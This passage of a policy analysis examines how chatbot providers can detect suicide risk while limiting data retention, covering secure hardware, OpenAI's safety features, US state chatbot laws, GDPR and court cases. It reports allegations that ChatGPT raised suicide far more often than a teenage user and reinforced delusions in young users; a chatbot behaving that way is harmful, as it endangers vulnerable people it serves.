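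Calculating a true-positive rate requires knowing how many real cases the detector missed. Users' reactions to alerts can't show this, because a missed case produces no alert. Google may be using the term to mean the share of alerts that are correct, which reactions could give some indication of.

Secure aggregation can measure how often people tap the helpline link in a suicide detector's banner without exposing anyone, but the tap rate alone cannot distinguish a poor detector from a much better one. Suppose that 2.1% of the people who see the banner tap the link. The detector could be right 12% of the time, with 10% of at-risk users and 1% of everyone else tapping. It could also be right half the time, with 3.2% of at-risk users and 1% of everyone else tapping.

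A provider could send every phone the same set of labelled test messages and add up the scores. This would show whether the detector malfunctions on certain phones, but not how accurately it classifies users' real messages.

A stronger model could also check the detector's work. Lagzdin and Ramage suggest this for Recorder, where a model inside the TEE could grade the summaries the phone produces. For suicide risk, however, this check would measure only how often the two models agree, and both might miss the same passive remarks. The content would also have to leave the phone, which Google promises will not happen with SafetyCore.

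A chat app could do this with messages that users agreed to upload, but it would need a lot of messages. If 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, as OpenAI estimated, a random sample of 200,000 messages, roughly twice the batch size that Tandon gives for Google's system, would include about 100 such messages.

People eventually have to read some real conversations to check the grading model's accuracy. A provider could ask volunteers to donate theirs, have clinicians label them, and measure how often the model agrees with the clinicians. It could then run the model inside the secure hardware on a much larger sample and correct the totals for the model's known errors. The correction would be wrong if volunteers wrote differently from other users, but the accuracy figure would at least be based on human judgement. For simpler questions, such as whether an update has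 doubled the number of alerts, encrypted totals alone are enough.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

Google's analytics systems release only totals, but OpenAI's Private Safety Processing releases a signal about one customer. OpenAI previewed it in August 2026 for businesses with zero data retention. Its software looks for misuse across related requests, while the content stays either on the customer's infrastructure or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. If the software finds a problem, the customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI sees only its category and severity. OpenAI can then decide whether to act, and the customer can share the content to appeal.

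The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Each conversation looks like ordinary research, but together they may indicate a cyberattack. Private Safety Processing does not cover consumer ChatGPT, Axios reported.

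OpenAI promised to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. Both appear to have happened, because by 23 November its developer guide documented two versions of the service and referred readers to the white paper. The guide does not include a launch date or the number of customers using the service.

In one version, the customer provides the storage. In the other, previously called "Eyes Off", OpenAI keeps encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages and excludes them from human review "unless required by applicable law". That exception may cover only suspected child abuse images, which OpenAI has to report, but the wording is broader and hard to reconcile with OpenAI's August announcement that its staff would have no copy of the keys. Under the guide, OpenAI may also withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models if this is reasonably necessary to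 investigate or prevent severe risks. After notifying the customer in writing, it may keep flagged content and have people read it.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, which appeared before the white paper was due, objected that hiding data from a company's employees does not hide it from the company's systems. OpenAI's software has to decrypt the content to scan it. That is true of every detector, including one in a TEE, so the important question is whether outsiders can check what else the software does with the text. The article noted that OpenAI had not published an independent audit of the design at the time.

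Keeping staff away from the content also makes mistakes harder to correct. Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a summary of a talk by the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges for such systems.

The design would not work well for monitoring the wellbeing of ordinary ChatGPT users. The label "suicide, high severity" reveals what a user may most want to keep private, whereas "cyber misuse, high severity" reveals little about a company's confidential code. There would also be no separate customer to investigate the alert, because the customer would be the person in distress. If OpenAI's staff wanted to call for help, they would have to act on the label alone. In the earlier example with 99% specificity, nearly nine in ten such labels were wrong.

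It could suit a hospital or university that offered its own chatbot and employed counsellors. The full alert would go to someone qualified to read the conversation and help, and OpenAI would not need to learn about it. The software can also connect separate conversations, which would help with cases like the painkiller question. But the institution would hold the conversations and have to tell users that its staff might read them. In a workplace, the same setup could show an employer which staff were suicidal.

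### Side channels and the trust that remains

An attacker who can't read the data in a TEE may still learn something from how the system behaves. These clues, called side channels, include the length of an encrypted message, the time a program takes and the order in which it uses memory. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not yet prevent these leaks. Gascón and Raykova cite recent research on such attacks, SNPeek and TDXray, and expect more to follow. Tandon promises in slides that a program's data stays secret even from the system's operator, but adds the footnote "With known attacks on current hardware".

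Detecting distress could easily create side channels. If a protected chatbot passed worrying messages to a slower model, an operator could guess from response times which users it had flagged. If an app uploaded only flagged conversations for analysis, the upload would itself label the user as flagged. To avoid this, every phone should upload a message of the same size on the same schedule, even when it has nothing to report, and the server should spend the same time processing each one. This wastes some computing power, but the amount should be minor for a small weekly report.

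Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Google's design assumes that AMD or Intel is independent of Google and does not collude with it. Attestation proves only that a server is running a particular program, so somebody still has to read the published code and watch the log for changes.

The app is a harder problem, because the provider usually writes the software that checks the server's attestation and encrypts the message. A dishonest provider could release a version that sends a readable copy elsewhere before encrypting the message, and the server's attestation would still be valid. Public logs of app versions, like SafetyCore's, don't help if everyone receives the same bad version.

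A government could also order the provider to publish a new access policy that allowed a program to release individual cases. Phones would accept the policy as long as it appeared in the public log, so people watching the log could at least raise the alarm. Data already uploaded would remain under the old policy, so the key service would not release the keys for that data to the new program.

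## What regulators require providers to report and keep

A provider can satisfy most US chatbot laws with tools much simpler than secure hardware. California's SB 243, the first broad state law on companion chatbots, requires providers to report one figure a year and describe their methods. But a second California law, signed in September 2026, will sometimes require providers to keep a child's conversations for three years.

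### California's yearly count

SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that give human-like replies, can meet a user's "social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Trade groups complained that this definition included general-purpose models, according to Bennett's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), an analysis for the California State Assembly.

Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), a provider may offer a companion chatbot only if it has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the provider must publish the details. From 1 July 2027, providers must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that gives the number of crisis referrals issued in the previous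 calendar year and describes their protocols. The report may not include identifiers or personal information, and the office posts the data online.

To report the number of referrals, a provider needs only a counter that goes up by one each time the software shows a referral. The counter stores no account number, message or risk score. The law requires a count of referrals, not people, so the provider doesn't need a list of the users it has already counted. If the detector runs on the user's phone, the provider would need some way to collect totals, such as secure aggregation.

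Providers have to count referrals as they make them. The first reports, due from July 2027, cover 2026, so a provider that discarded every score that year without counting its referrals cannot reconstruct the total.

SB 243 also requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", which is odd because providers only have to report a count of referrals. This would have made more sense in the July 2025 version of the bill. As Bennett describes it, that version required providers to report how often they detected suicidal ideation and how often the chatbot itself raised the subject. It also required regular independent audits, with a public summary. Trade groups objected that the reports and audits would be costly, and the final law requires neither the two counts nor the audits.

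SB 243 does not define "evidence-based". Hanson knows of no scalable, highly accurate or universally validated method of predicting suicidal intent outside clinical settings. If "evidence-based" meant "highly accurate", probably no provider could comply. A more workable reading is that the provider must have tested its detector against clinicians' judgements, which it can do without storing its users' chats.

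Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. A provider cannot use a yearly total to prove that a particular user saw a hotline number, so the right to sue gives providers a reason to keep more data than the law requires.

### Oregon, Washington, Connecticut and other states

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws by the middle of the year, though it named only eleven. According to Hanson, most laws of this kind require providers to report or publish total referrals. Gluck, in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, sets out the provisions of the three West Coast laws:

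| | California SB 243 | Oregon SB 1546 | Washington HB 2225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026, with reports from July 2027 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Standard for detection | "Evidence-based methods" | "Evidence-based methods" | "Reasonable methods" |
| What the provider counts | Crisis referrals in the previous calendar year | The same | The same |
| Where the count appears | In a report to a state office, which posts it | In a public report on a website | On the provider's website and in its app |
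| Private lawsuits | Yes, for at least $1,000 per violation | Yes, for at least $1,000 per violation | Yes, under the state's consumer protection law, with no fixed minimum |

Gluck comments that California and Oregon go further than Washington by requiring formal reports. The difference is small in practice, because Washington requires providers to publish the same number that those reports contain.

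The three laws differ more in what a detector has to look for. Washington includes eating disorders, so a provider must distinguish a dangerous diet from an ordinary one. Oregon includes the intent to self-harm, and requires "additional intervention" when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. *The Rest of the West*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank, points out that Oregon does not define this intervention. A chatbot can detect repeated statements within one conversation without storing anything, but detecting them across conversations would require at least a short-lived record. A failed Virginia bill would have required providers to make reasonable efforts to notify emergency services or the police in some high-risk situations.

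Connecticut's SB 5, passed in 2026, requires providers to use "clinical best practices and expertise" when responding to suicidal users. Connecticut and Rhode Island also require providers' protocols to cover threats to other people, which widens the range of sensitive labels a detector produces. Hanson writes that California, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington allow private lawsuits, and that enforcement otherwise generally falls to the state's attorney general.

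### Why a referral count says little

A rise in referrals could mean that more users are in distress, that the detector has improved, or that it has begun raising more false alarms. Suppose that a chatbot has a million users and shows one referral to each user its detector flags:

| What changed | Users at risk | Share of them detected | False-alarm rate | Referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,500 | 50% | 0.10% | 1,749 |
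| More distress | 2,700 | 50% | 0.10% | 2,347 |
| Better detector | 1,500 | 90% | 0.10% | 2,349 |
| More false alarms | 1,500 | 50% | 0.16% | 2,348 |

Referrals rise by about a third in each case, so someone reading the yearly report could not tell which change had happened. The first is bad news about users, the second is good news about the provider, and the third means that hundreds more people saw a helpline they did not need.

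The count also depends on how the provider displays referrals. After Anthropic's helpline banner appears, it does not appear again for about two hours. A longer pause would lower the count even if users' wellbeing stayed the same. A provider that showed the hotline number in every conversation would report a very high count. The count would also rise as the number of users grew, and none of the three West Coast laws requires providers to publish the number of users alongside it.

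The earlier version of SB 243 would have required providers to count detected cases, but that figure has much the same weakness because it also depends on the detector. The bill's other proposed count, how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide, would have been more useful. It measures the product's behaviour, and a provider could collect it by model version without labelling any user. That count would also contain errors, but a sharp rise after an update would be a clear reason to investigate.

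### Adam's Law and the three-year rule

California's SB 1119 is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the bill. Most of its requirements take effect on 1 July 2027. Providers must either determine every user's age or apply child protections to everyone (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*).

Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that providers would have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) is more flexible. If a provider determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat", it can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless this would put the child at risk of serious harm, or it can connect the child directly to a crisis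 helpline.

The law also requires a provider to keep certain conversations once it has given notice of such a threat, or knows from the child's conversations that the child has died or seriously self-harmed. For at least three years, the provider must preserve any record of a conversation that indicates self-harm or a risk of it, and it may not delete the child's account. If it hasn't yet notified a parent, it must do so where practicable.

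A provider that only connects the child to a helpline may not trigger this duty, because Adam's Law uses the word "notice" for telling a parent but not for the helpline option. A court could read the term more broadly. If the narrower reading is right, a provider that wants to keep as little data as possible has a reason to prefer the helpline.

The duty covers "any record", which suggests that a provider must save conversations that still exist but does not have to record every conversation in case a child is later harmed. If a provider deletes temporary chats after 72 hours and learns of a death a week later, it may have nothing to preserve. But if it alerts a parent during a conversation, it must save that conversation and find any earlier chats that show risk, probably by running a detector over the child's stored history. This is much narrower than keeping everyone's chats, but the archive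 would contain some of the most sensitive conversations the provider has.

Other parts of Adam's Law limit what providers can remember. By default, a chatbot may not use a child's earlier conversations in later ones, and only a parent can change this setting. The law exempts information needed for the child's safety, so it appears to allow something like OpenAI's safety summaries. Users aged 16 or 17 can return to saved chats as long as the provider doesn't use those chats to build "durable profiles".

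Lawmakers removed independent audits from SB 243, but Adam's Law requires them for children's safety. Providers must complete the first by 2029, though those with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. While a chatbot is in use and for five years afterward, its provider must keep the documents that auditors need. The audits examine the provider's policies, tests and internal controls, and the law does not expressly require auditors to read users' conversations.

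Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can also sue over failures in the crisis protocol, but not over breaches of the duty to preserve conversations.

### A proposal to pause the conversation

Another California bill, AB 1988, would have required human review of some conversations. As introduced in February 2026, it would have made a chatbot stop replying for 20 minutes if a user repeated or escalated a statement of intent to harm themselves or someone else. Under the stricter April version, the chatbot would warn the user and display crisis contacts after a first "credible crisis expression". After a second within 72 hours, it would stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the statements in context, decided what to do and documented the reasons. The provider's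 policy could include suspending the account or notifying the authorities.

A timer is enough to implement the 72-hour rule, but a moderator reviewing a statement can judge it in context only if the provider has kept the surrounding conversation, and possibly the one from two days earlier. The bill would also have required providers to document every credible crisis expression they detected, what they did about it and how long each pause lasted. From 2028, they would have had to report this information annually without identifying anyone.

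Waiting for a second flag would prevent many mistaken pauses. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of messages and a user sends 21 messages in three days, the chance of at least one false flag is about 2%, but the chance of two is about 0.02%. These figures assume that the errors are independent, which they wouldn't be for a crime writer whose drafts regularly set off the detector. That writer could be locked out repeatedly and have a moderator read the drafts each time.

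Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, a crisis-care organisation, sponsored the bill and argued that timely human intervention can reduce the risk of harm within minutes. But a chatbot company's moderator may not be a crisis counsellor, and the bill set no time limit for the review. According to the Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1988 (Pellerin)* (2026), the bill's author relayed concerns that the definition of a crisis expression might be too broad.

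AB 1988 passed the Assembly but apparently went no further. GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026), last updated on 3 July, lists three Senate committee hearings in June, all cancelled at the request of the bill's author. CalMatters (2026) has since begun moving its legislative tracker site to the 2027–2028 session, so the bill has almost certainly lapsed, though a legislator could introduce a new version.

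### Health-data laws and the GDPR

Privacy laws restrict what providers can do with the labels that chatbot laws lead them to create. From January 2027, Washington will require providers to detect suicidal thoughts, but the state's My Health My Data Act treats an inferred mental state as health data. Hanson writes that Connecticut's privacy law does the same.

The Washington act counts inferring health data as collecting it, so it covers a detector even if the provider quickly deletes the score. The provider needs the user's consent unless the inference is necessary for a service the user has requested. A provider could reasonably argue that a chatbot legally required to check for suicidal thoughts cannot operate without making that inference. This argument is strong if the provider uses the score to shape the next reply, but much weaker if it keeps the score for a month. The provider can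 therefore most easily comply with both the chatbot law and the privacy law by using the score once and then deleting it.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) creates a similar problem. Article 9 prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the article also covers information that reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly. Explicit consent is one exception, but a provider would have to ask for it before a crisis, and the user could later withdraw it. Another exception allows processing to protect a person's life, but only if they are physically or legally incapable of consenting, and most adults typing to a chatbot are capable. A third covers substantial public interest, but it needs a basis in EU or national law.

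A provider with a valid exception must still meet Article 5's limits on how much data it keeps and for how long. Discarding a score after using it for one reply fits these limits well. Facebook's practice of storing even low suicide-risk scores for 30 days would be hard to justify under them. The provider must also be able to demonstrate that it complies with Article 5, but it can do much of this with design documents and deletion tests instead of users' conversations.

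### What the EU AI Act could add

The EU AI Act's main logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which probably don't include an ordinary text detector that shows a helpline banner. The Act lists emotion recognition as high-risk, but defines it as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. That definition excludes a detector that reads only text, but could cover one that analyses a user's tone in voice mode. Systems for dispatching emergency services or setting their priorities are also high-risk, so a detector that ranked cases for ambulance crews might be covered. A detector sold as a medical device might be covered too, if it needed outside certification.

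Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Article 19 requires their providers to keep those logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. These duties do not necessarily require storing conversations. The Act requires logs to include certain input data for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, but has no such requirement for the detectors described here.

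The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has been moving to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other regulated products.

Since August 2025, companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to track, document and report serious incidents, which can include a death or serious harm to someone's health. If a user died after a chatbot encouraged suicide, the company might have to investigate and keep records of the case. The duty does not require it to record every user's mental state.

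### Whether detection requires retention

In the Future of Privacy Forum's account of this conflict, Hanson rightly says that providers must analyse conversations heavily to identify suicide risk effectively, since a detector has to process the text. Hanson's claim that they must also retain sensitive health-related data is too broad. A detector can score the current conversation and then discard the score, and neither SB 243 nor the Oregon and Washington provisions on detection and reporting require a provider to store the text or the score. Providers do need to retain data for particular additional tasks, such as connecting remarks made on different days, reviewing a case later or complying with the three-year rule in Adam's Law.

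Hanson's best argument is that privacy protections can make a detector harder to train. Developers need realistic clinical text, but removing the 18 identifiers listed in HIPAA's "Safe Harbor" rule can also remove context the model needs, and keeping more of that context makes it easier to identify the people who wrote the text. Laws that let people withdraw consent, such as Vermont's H 814, could also exclude some of the people whose language the detector most needs to learn. These are real problems for collecting the examples used to build and test a detector, but they do not show that a provider must keep the chats of everyone the finished detector monitors.

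Hanson also warns that providers will struggle to report accurately because detectors miss passive suicidal thoughts. But the West Coast laws require a count of referrals issued, which a provider can report exactly even if its detector missed half the people at risk. An accurate count therefore wouldn't show how many people were at risk.

One of the proposed remedies would require providers to keep more data. Hanson suggests having people review cases that the model may have missed, so reviewers would need to read conversations it did not flag. In the earlier example of a million users and a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, about 989,000 users were not flagged, and 150 of them were at risk. Reviewers choosing at random would have to check about 6,600 unflagged users, on average, to find one person at risk.

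Hanson also suggests clearer legal protection for providers that try to balance safety and privacy. A law could let a provider discard the conversation and the score after making a referral, and bar courts from treating their absence as evidence that the provider failed to act. Providers would then have less reason to store conversations solely to defend themselves, though an injured user might lose evidence.

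## What clinicians, emergency contacts and courts need

A yearly total of crisis referrals may help a state office spot a trend, but it is no use to a psychiatrist deciding whether to send a patient home tonight, or to a jury deciding whether a chatbot contributed to a death. They need facts about one person. Even so, most people who might act on a case need much less than everything the user wrote:

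| Who has to act | What they need | What they can usually do without |
|---|---|---|
| A moderator already in the chat | The conversation so far | The user's name |
| A friend or parent | The user's name and a reason to check in | The transcript |
| A clinician | What the person said about plans and means, with dates | Most of the transcript |
| Police or an ambulance crew | A location and the nature of the danger | The user's history |
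| A court | The exact words, and how the provider's detector scored them at the time | Other users' chats |

### What a clinical record contains

A clinician assessing suicide risk asks whether the patient wants to die, intends to act, has a plan and the means to carry it out, or has tried before. The clinician then records the answers, anything that may protect the patient, their own judgement, and what they did about it.

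When suicidal thoughts began and how they have changed matter as much as the answers themselves. Someone who has had passive thoughts of death for ten years, at about the same level, is in a different position from someone who had none in March and chose a method in April. A detector could give both people the same score today, and a score that fades over time would not reliably separate them either.

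Clinicians also keep records for much longer than any safety note is likely to last. HIPAA sets no retention period for medical records, so the requirements come mostly from state law. California psychologists, for example, must keep a patient's records for at least seven years after discharge. If the patient is a child, the seven years start at their eighteenth birthday.

Therapists may also have a duty to warn. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and he later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Most states now have some version of this duty, though some permit a warning without requiring one.

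A therapist's duty to warn concerns danger to others. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeal court declined to extend it to warning the parents of a suicidal patient, although a therapist who treats such a patient carelessly can still be liable for malpractice. HIPAA allows but does not require a clinician to disclose information to prevent a serious and imminent threat, including a threat to the patient.

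None of these rules applies to a general chatbot as such. Its provider has no clinical licence and no patients, and US law does not usually require people to rescue strangers. A court might decide that a company has a greater duty to someone who confides in its product every night, but the question is unsettled.

If a clinic provides a mental health app, the messages may become part of the patient's record, HIPAA covers the company that processes them for the clinic, and the clinician's own duties still apply. If the app is a medical device, its manufacturer must also report to the US regulator any death or serious injury the app may have caused, normally within 30 days. An app that anyone can download without seeing a clinician may be subject to none of these requirements.

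Monitoring can create legal risk for a clinic too. If an app flags a threat on Friday night and nobody reads the alert until Monday, a lawyer could argue that the clinic should have known about the threat. A clinic therefore has reason either to have staff read alerts promptly or not to collect them.

### Trusted Contact, step by step

OpenAI's main way of involving another person when an adult user may be suicidal is an optional feature that began rolling out in May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and the help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describe how it works:

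1. The user names one adult in ChatGPT's settings and gives an email address and, ideally, a phone number.
2. The contact receives an invitation that explains the role, and has a week to accept it.
3. Automated monitoring flags a conversation that suggests a serious concern about suicide. ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and encourages the user to get in touch with them first.
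4. Trained reviewers read the conversation. OpenAI aims to finish this within an hour.
5. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message. It gives the general reason, that the user discussed suicide in a worrying way, and suggests checking in. It includes no chat details or transcript.

The design is careful to get the user's consent before a crisis and to tell them about a flag before any reviewer reads the chat. But the privacy protection mostly limits what the contact learns. OpenAI's reviewers still see the conversation, and the help page gives a retention period for the contact's details but not for the flag or the reviewers' decision.

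Users can remove their contact at any time, so someone set on dying could remove theirs as soon as the early warning appeared. OpenAI does not say whether removing the contact would stop a review already under way.

An emergency contact who receives a vague message cannot tell whether the user described a plan or made a bleak joke. The sample message includes a warning that the system may have misread the conversation, and its purpose is to get the contact to call the user and find out. More detail might help the contact judge the urgency, but it would also reveal something the user had chosen to tell only a chatbot.

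Trusted Contact can help only people who set it up. When NPR tested the sign-up process (*ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis*, 2026), ChatGPT did not mention the feature to a new user and at first suggested that it belonged to another app. The feature did not work in voice conversations. OpenAI reported "good adoption" but gave no figures.

Psychologists interviewed by NPR disagreed about who would use the emergency contact feature. In Ursula Whiteside's focus groups, people who had experienced suicidal thoughts wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, so those who have never told anyone about their thoughts may be reluctant to name a contact. Both are probably right, which would mean the feature will work best for people who already have someone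 to confide in.

Human review may also be hard to expand. NPR estimated from OpenAI's figures that 1.35 million users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If 1% of them had a contact and the detector flagged each of them once, reviewers would receive 13,500 real cases a week. At ten minutes each, these would occupy about 13 reviewers around the clock. If only 12% of flags were right, as in the earlier example, the false ones would raise the number of reviewers to more than 100. OpenAI can reduce the load by flagging only the most serious conversations, but it would then miss others. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny group reviewing ChatGPT messages could not keep up with the disturbing content, and that one former reviewer felt as if she read people's diaries for a living.

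### A response within 71 seconds

People can respond much faster if they are already in the conversation. Supportiv, a US company, runs anonymous group chats in which a trained moderator talks with up to five people who have similar problems. *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* (2026) analysed 169,181 of these chats from 2024. When a user turned out to be actively suicidal, the moderator began a risk assessment an average of 71 seconds after the AI alert. The standard deviation was 89 seconds, so some users waited several minutes.

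The moderator asked directly whether the user wanted to kill themselves right now. If the user said yes, or would not commit to staying safe for 24 hours, the service redirected them to a page of crisis lines and emergency services. The redirect came, on average, about four minutes after the last assessment question, partly because moderators kept talking with the user.

The study shows this arrangement is workable, but not that the AI sped up the moderators' response or saved anyone. It had no comparison group of moderators working without alerts. The detector flagged the danger first in 81% of active cases, but the moderators might have noticed it moments later anyway. Because users were anonymous, the researchers had no obvious way to learn whether anyone called a crisis line.

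The accuracy figures need similar caution. The detector agreed with moderators 90% of the time, but the moderators could see its alerts, so their judgements were not independent. Outsiders cannot test the detector because it is proprietary, and all the study's authors are current or former Supportiv employees.

Even on these figures, the detector would not transfer well to a general chatbot. It found 87.5% of the cases that moderators confirmed and wrongly flagged 9.5% of other chats. About one chat in twelve on the service involved suicidal thoughts, so slightly under half of the alerts were right, which is tolerable. (The paper's figure of 3.2% is a share of visits, although its abstract calls it a share of chats.) If 0.15% of a general chatbot's users were at risk, only about 1.4% of the alerts would be right.

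The most useful finding for privacy is that moderators could act on individual cases using only the conversation, without the person's name or history. But they could not send help to someone who stopped replying. A chatbot provider could copy part of this approach by offering a suicidal user a live counsellor and sharing the current chat only if the user agreed.

### When OpenAI contacts the police

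In August 2025 OpenAI said it might refer a user to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It was not referring self-harm cases, because it considered conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private. Not referring these cases also spares people in distress a frightening police visit, which is especially important because many flags are wrong.

The policy still seems to hold for adults, although OpenAI has not clearly restated it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) promises to notify the police of imminent and credible risks to others. For self-harm, it describes crisis resources, encouragement to seek help, and notices to parents or chosen contacts.

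OpenAI's position on teenagers is less clear. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI said it was working out when to contact emergency services, for instance if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and it could not reach a parent. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it could be "reasonable" to alert the authorities when minors express suicidal intent, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*. The company's current help page on parental controls describes alerts to parents but no step involving the police.

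The police can also approach OpenAI themselves. Under a policy that took effect in January 2026, OpenAI may give them user data without a court order or other legal process if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). That person could be the user, for example if a worried relative had called the police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026 but doesn't show how many concerned suicide.

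OpenAI has already loosened its criteria for reporting potential violence to police. In June 2025 it banned the ChatGPT account of a person who later carried out the killings in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Its reviewers had considered referring the account to police but had not found credible and imminent planning. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company now used more flexible criteria and would have referred the account under them. A user no longer has to mention a target, method and time for OpenAI to make a referral.

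Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline. Without earlier figures or the number of cases reviewed, nobody can tell whether referrals rose or how selective the reviewers were.

OpenAI already had the detector, the stored chats and the reviewers, so it could widen its criteria without building a new system. Its promise not to call the police about self-harm is also a policy that it could change after a public tragedy, though the changes so far do not mean that it will start reporting suicidal users.

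### What chat logs prove in court

Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. *OpenAI announces parental controls for ChatGPT after teen suicide lawsuit* summarises court documents that describe 377 messages flagged for self-harm. ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. A family could not show any of this from aggregate figures, and the flags help establish what the company's systems had detected while the conversations continued.

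Accuracy figures can mislead a court. According to Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, the lawsuit claims OpenAI's moderation technology detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. If 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, as OpenAI has estimated, a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.95% accurate. The flags on Adam's own messages are much better evidence than an overall accuracy figure.

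The suits by state attorneys general rely less on any one person's chats. On 14 October 2026, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in separate state courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports the states' claims that the company designed ChatGPT to win users' trust and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. OpenAI replied that it has built industry-leading protections for different ages and will keep improving them.

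The states are suing under consumer protection laws, as AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) explains. Such a case depends largely on what a company told the public and whether it was true. Florida sued in June, and the first page of the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) cites OpenAI's web page for parents. To show how the chatbot behaved, a state could use conversations that families provide, its own test accounts and the company's internal test results. It might also ask for a sample of other users' chats, but would not need every chat.

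These cases could suggest that deletion protects companies. If Adam's chats had disappeared after 30 days, his parents might never have learned what ChatGPT told him, and OpenAI's account of its safeguards would have been hard to challenge. The cases could also suggest that keeping a log for one family's benefit exposes everyone else whose chats are in the same database. The copyright suit described earlier led to an order to preserve the deleted chats of users who were not involved in the case. Governments also made 146 requests for the content of OpenAI users' data in the first half of 2026.

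People who use a chatbot as a therapist have less legal protection than patients do. Since *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), US federal courts have generally protected what a patient tells a licensed psychotherapist from use as evidence, but that privilege does not cover chatbots.

Both readings are right, but they concern different data. A family needs one account's chats and labels, so its claim does not justify storing everyone's. But nobody knows beforehand which account will matter. A partial solution is to give each user their own record instead of storing it centrally.

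### Records that users hold themselves

A user-held record could contain the conversation, the detector's scores and what the chatbot did in response, such as showing a helpline. The app would store it on the user's device, or on the provider's server, encrypted with a key that only the user holds. A user could show a therapist dated entries from the past two weeks and keep the rest private. The therapist could then see changes over time, which a total cannot show.

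A court would want to know whether the user had altered the record. The provider could digitally sign each entry when creating it, so that anyone could detect a later change without the provider keeping a copy. Numbering the entries would show whether any were missing. Some users might find their risk scores upsetting, so the app should probably hide them unless the user asks to see them.

Users can be pressured or forced to share the record. A controlling partner could insist on seeing it, a judge in a custody case could order a parent to produce it, and the police could search the phone. But each of these exposes one person, whereas a theft of records from the provider could expose millions.

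The more serious limitation is that people may share nothing. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health analyst, died by suicide in February 2025 after confiding for months in a ChatGPT therapist she called Harry. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that her parents, best friend and human therapist did not know how serious her condition was. ChatGPT had recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. A few dated extracts from the nearly 1,800 pages of chats could have revealed the danger to her therapist, but if she had controlled the record, her therapist would have seen them only if she had decided to share them.

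### When the user has died

Rottenberg's family learned about Harry months later, when her best friend looked through her laptop. Her parents chose not to sue, and her mother, a journalist, has used the conversations to argue for changes in the AI industry. If the chats had been encrypted with a key that only Rottenberg knew, her family could not have read them or used them in this way.

Families' legal access to a dead user's conversations is uncertain. In most US states, a company must give an executor the contents of a dead person's electronic communications only if the person consented or a court orders it. Legislators wrote these rules with email and social media in mind, and it is unclear how they apply to chatbot conversations. The GDPR does not cover dead people's data, though EU countries can make their own rules.

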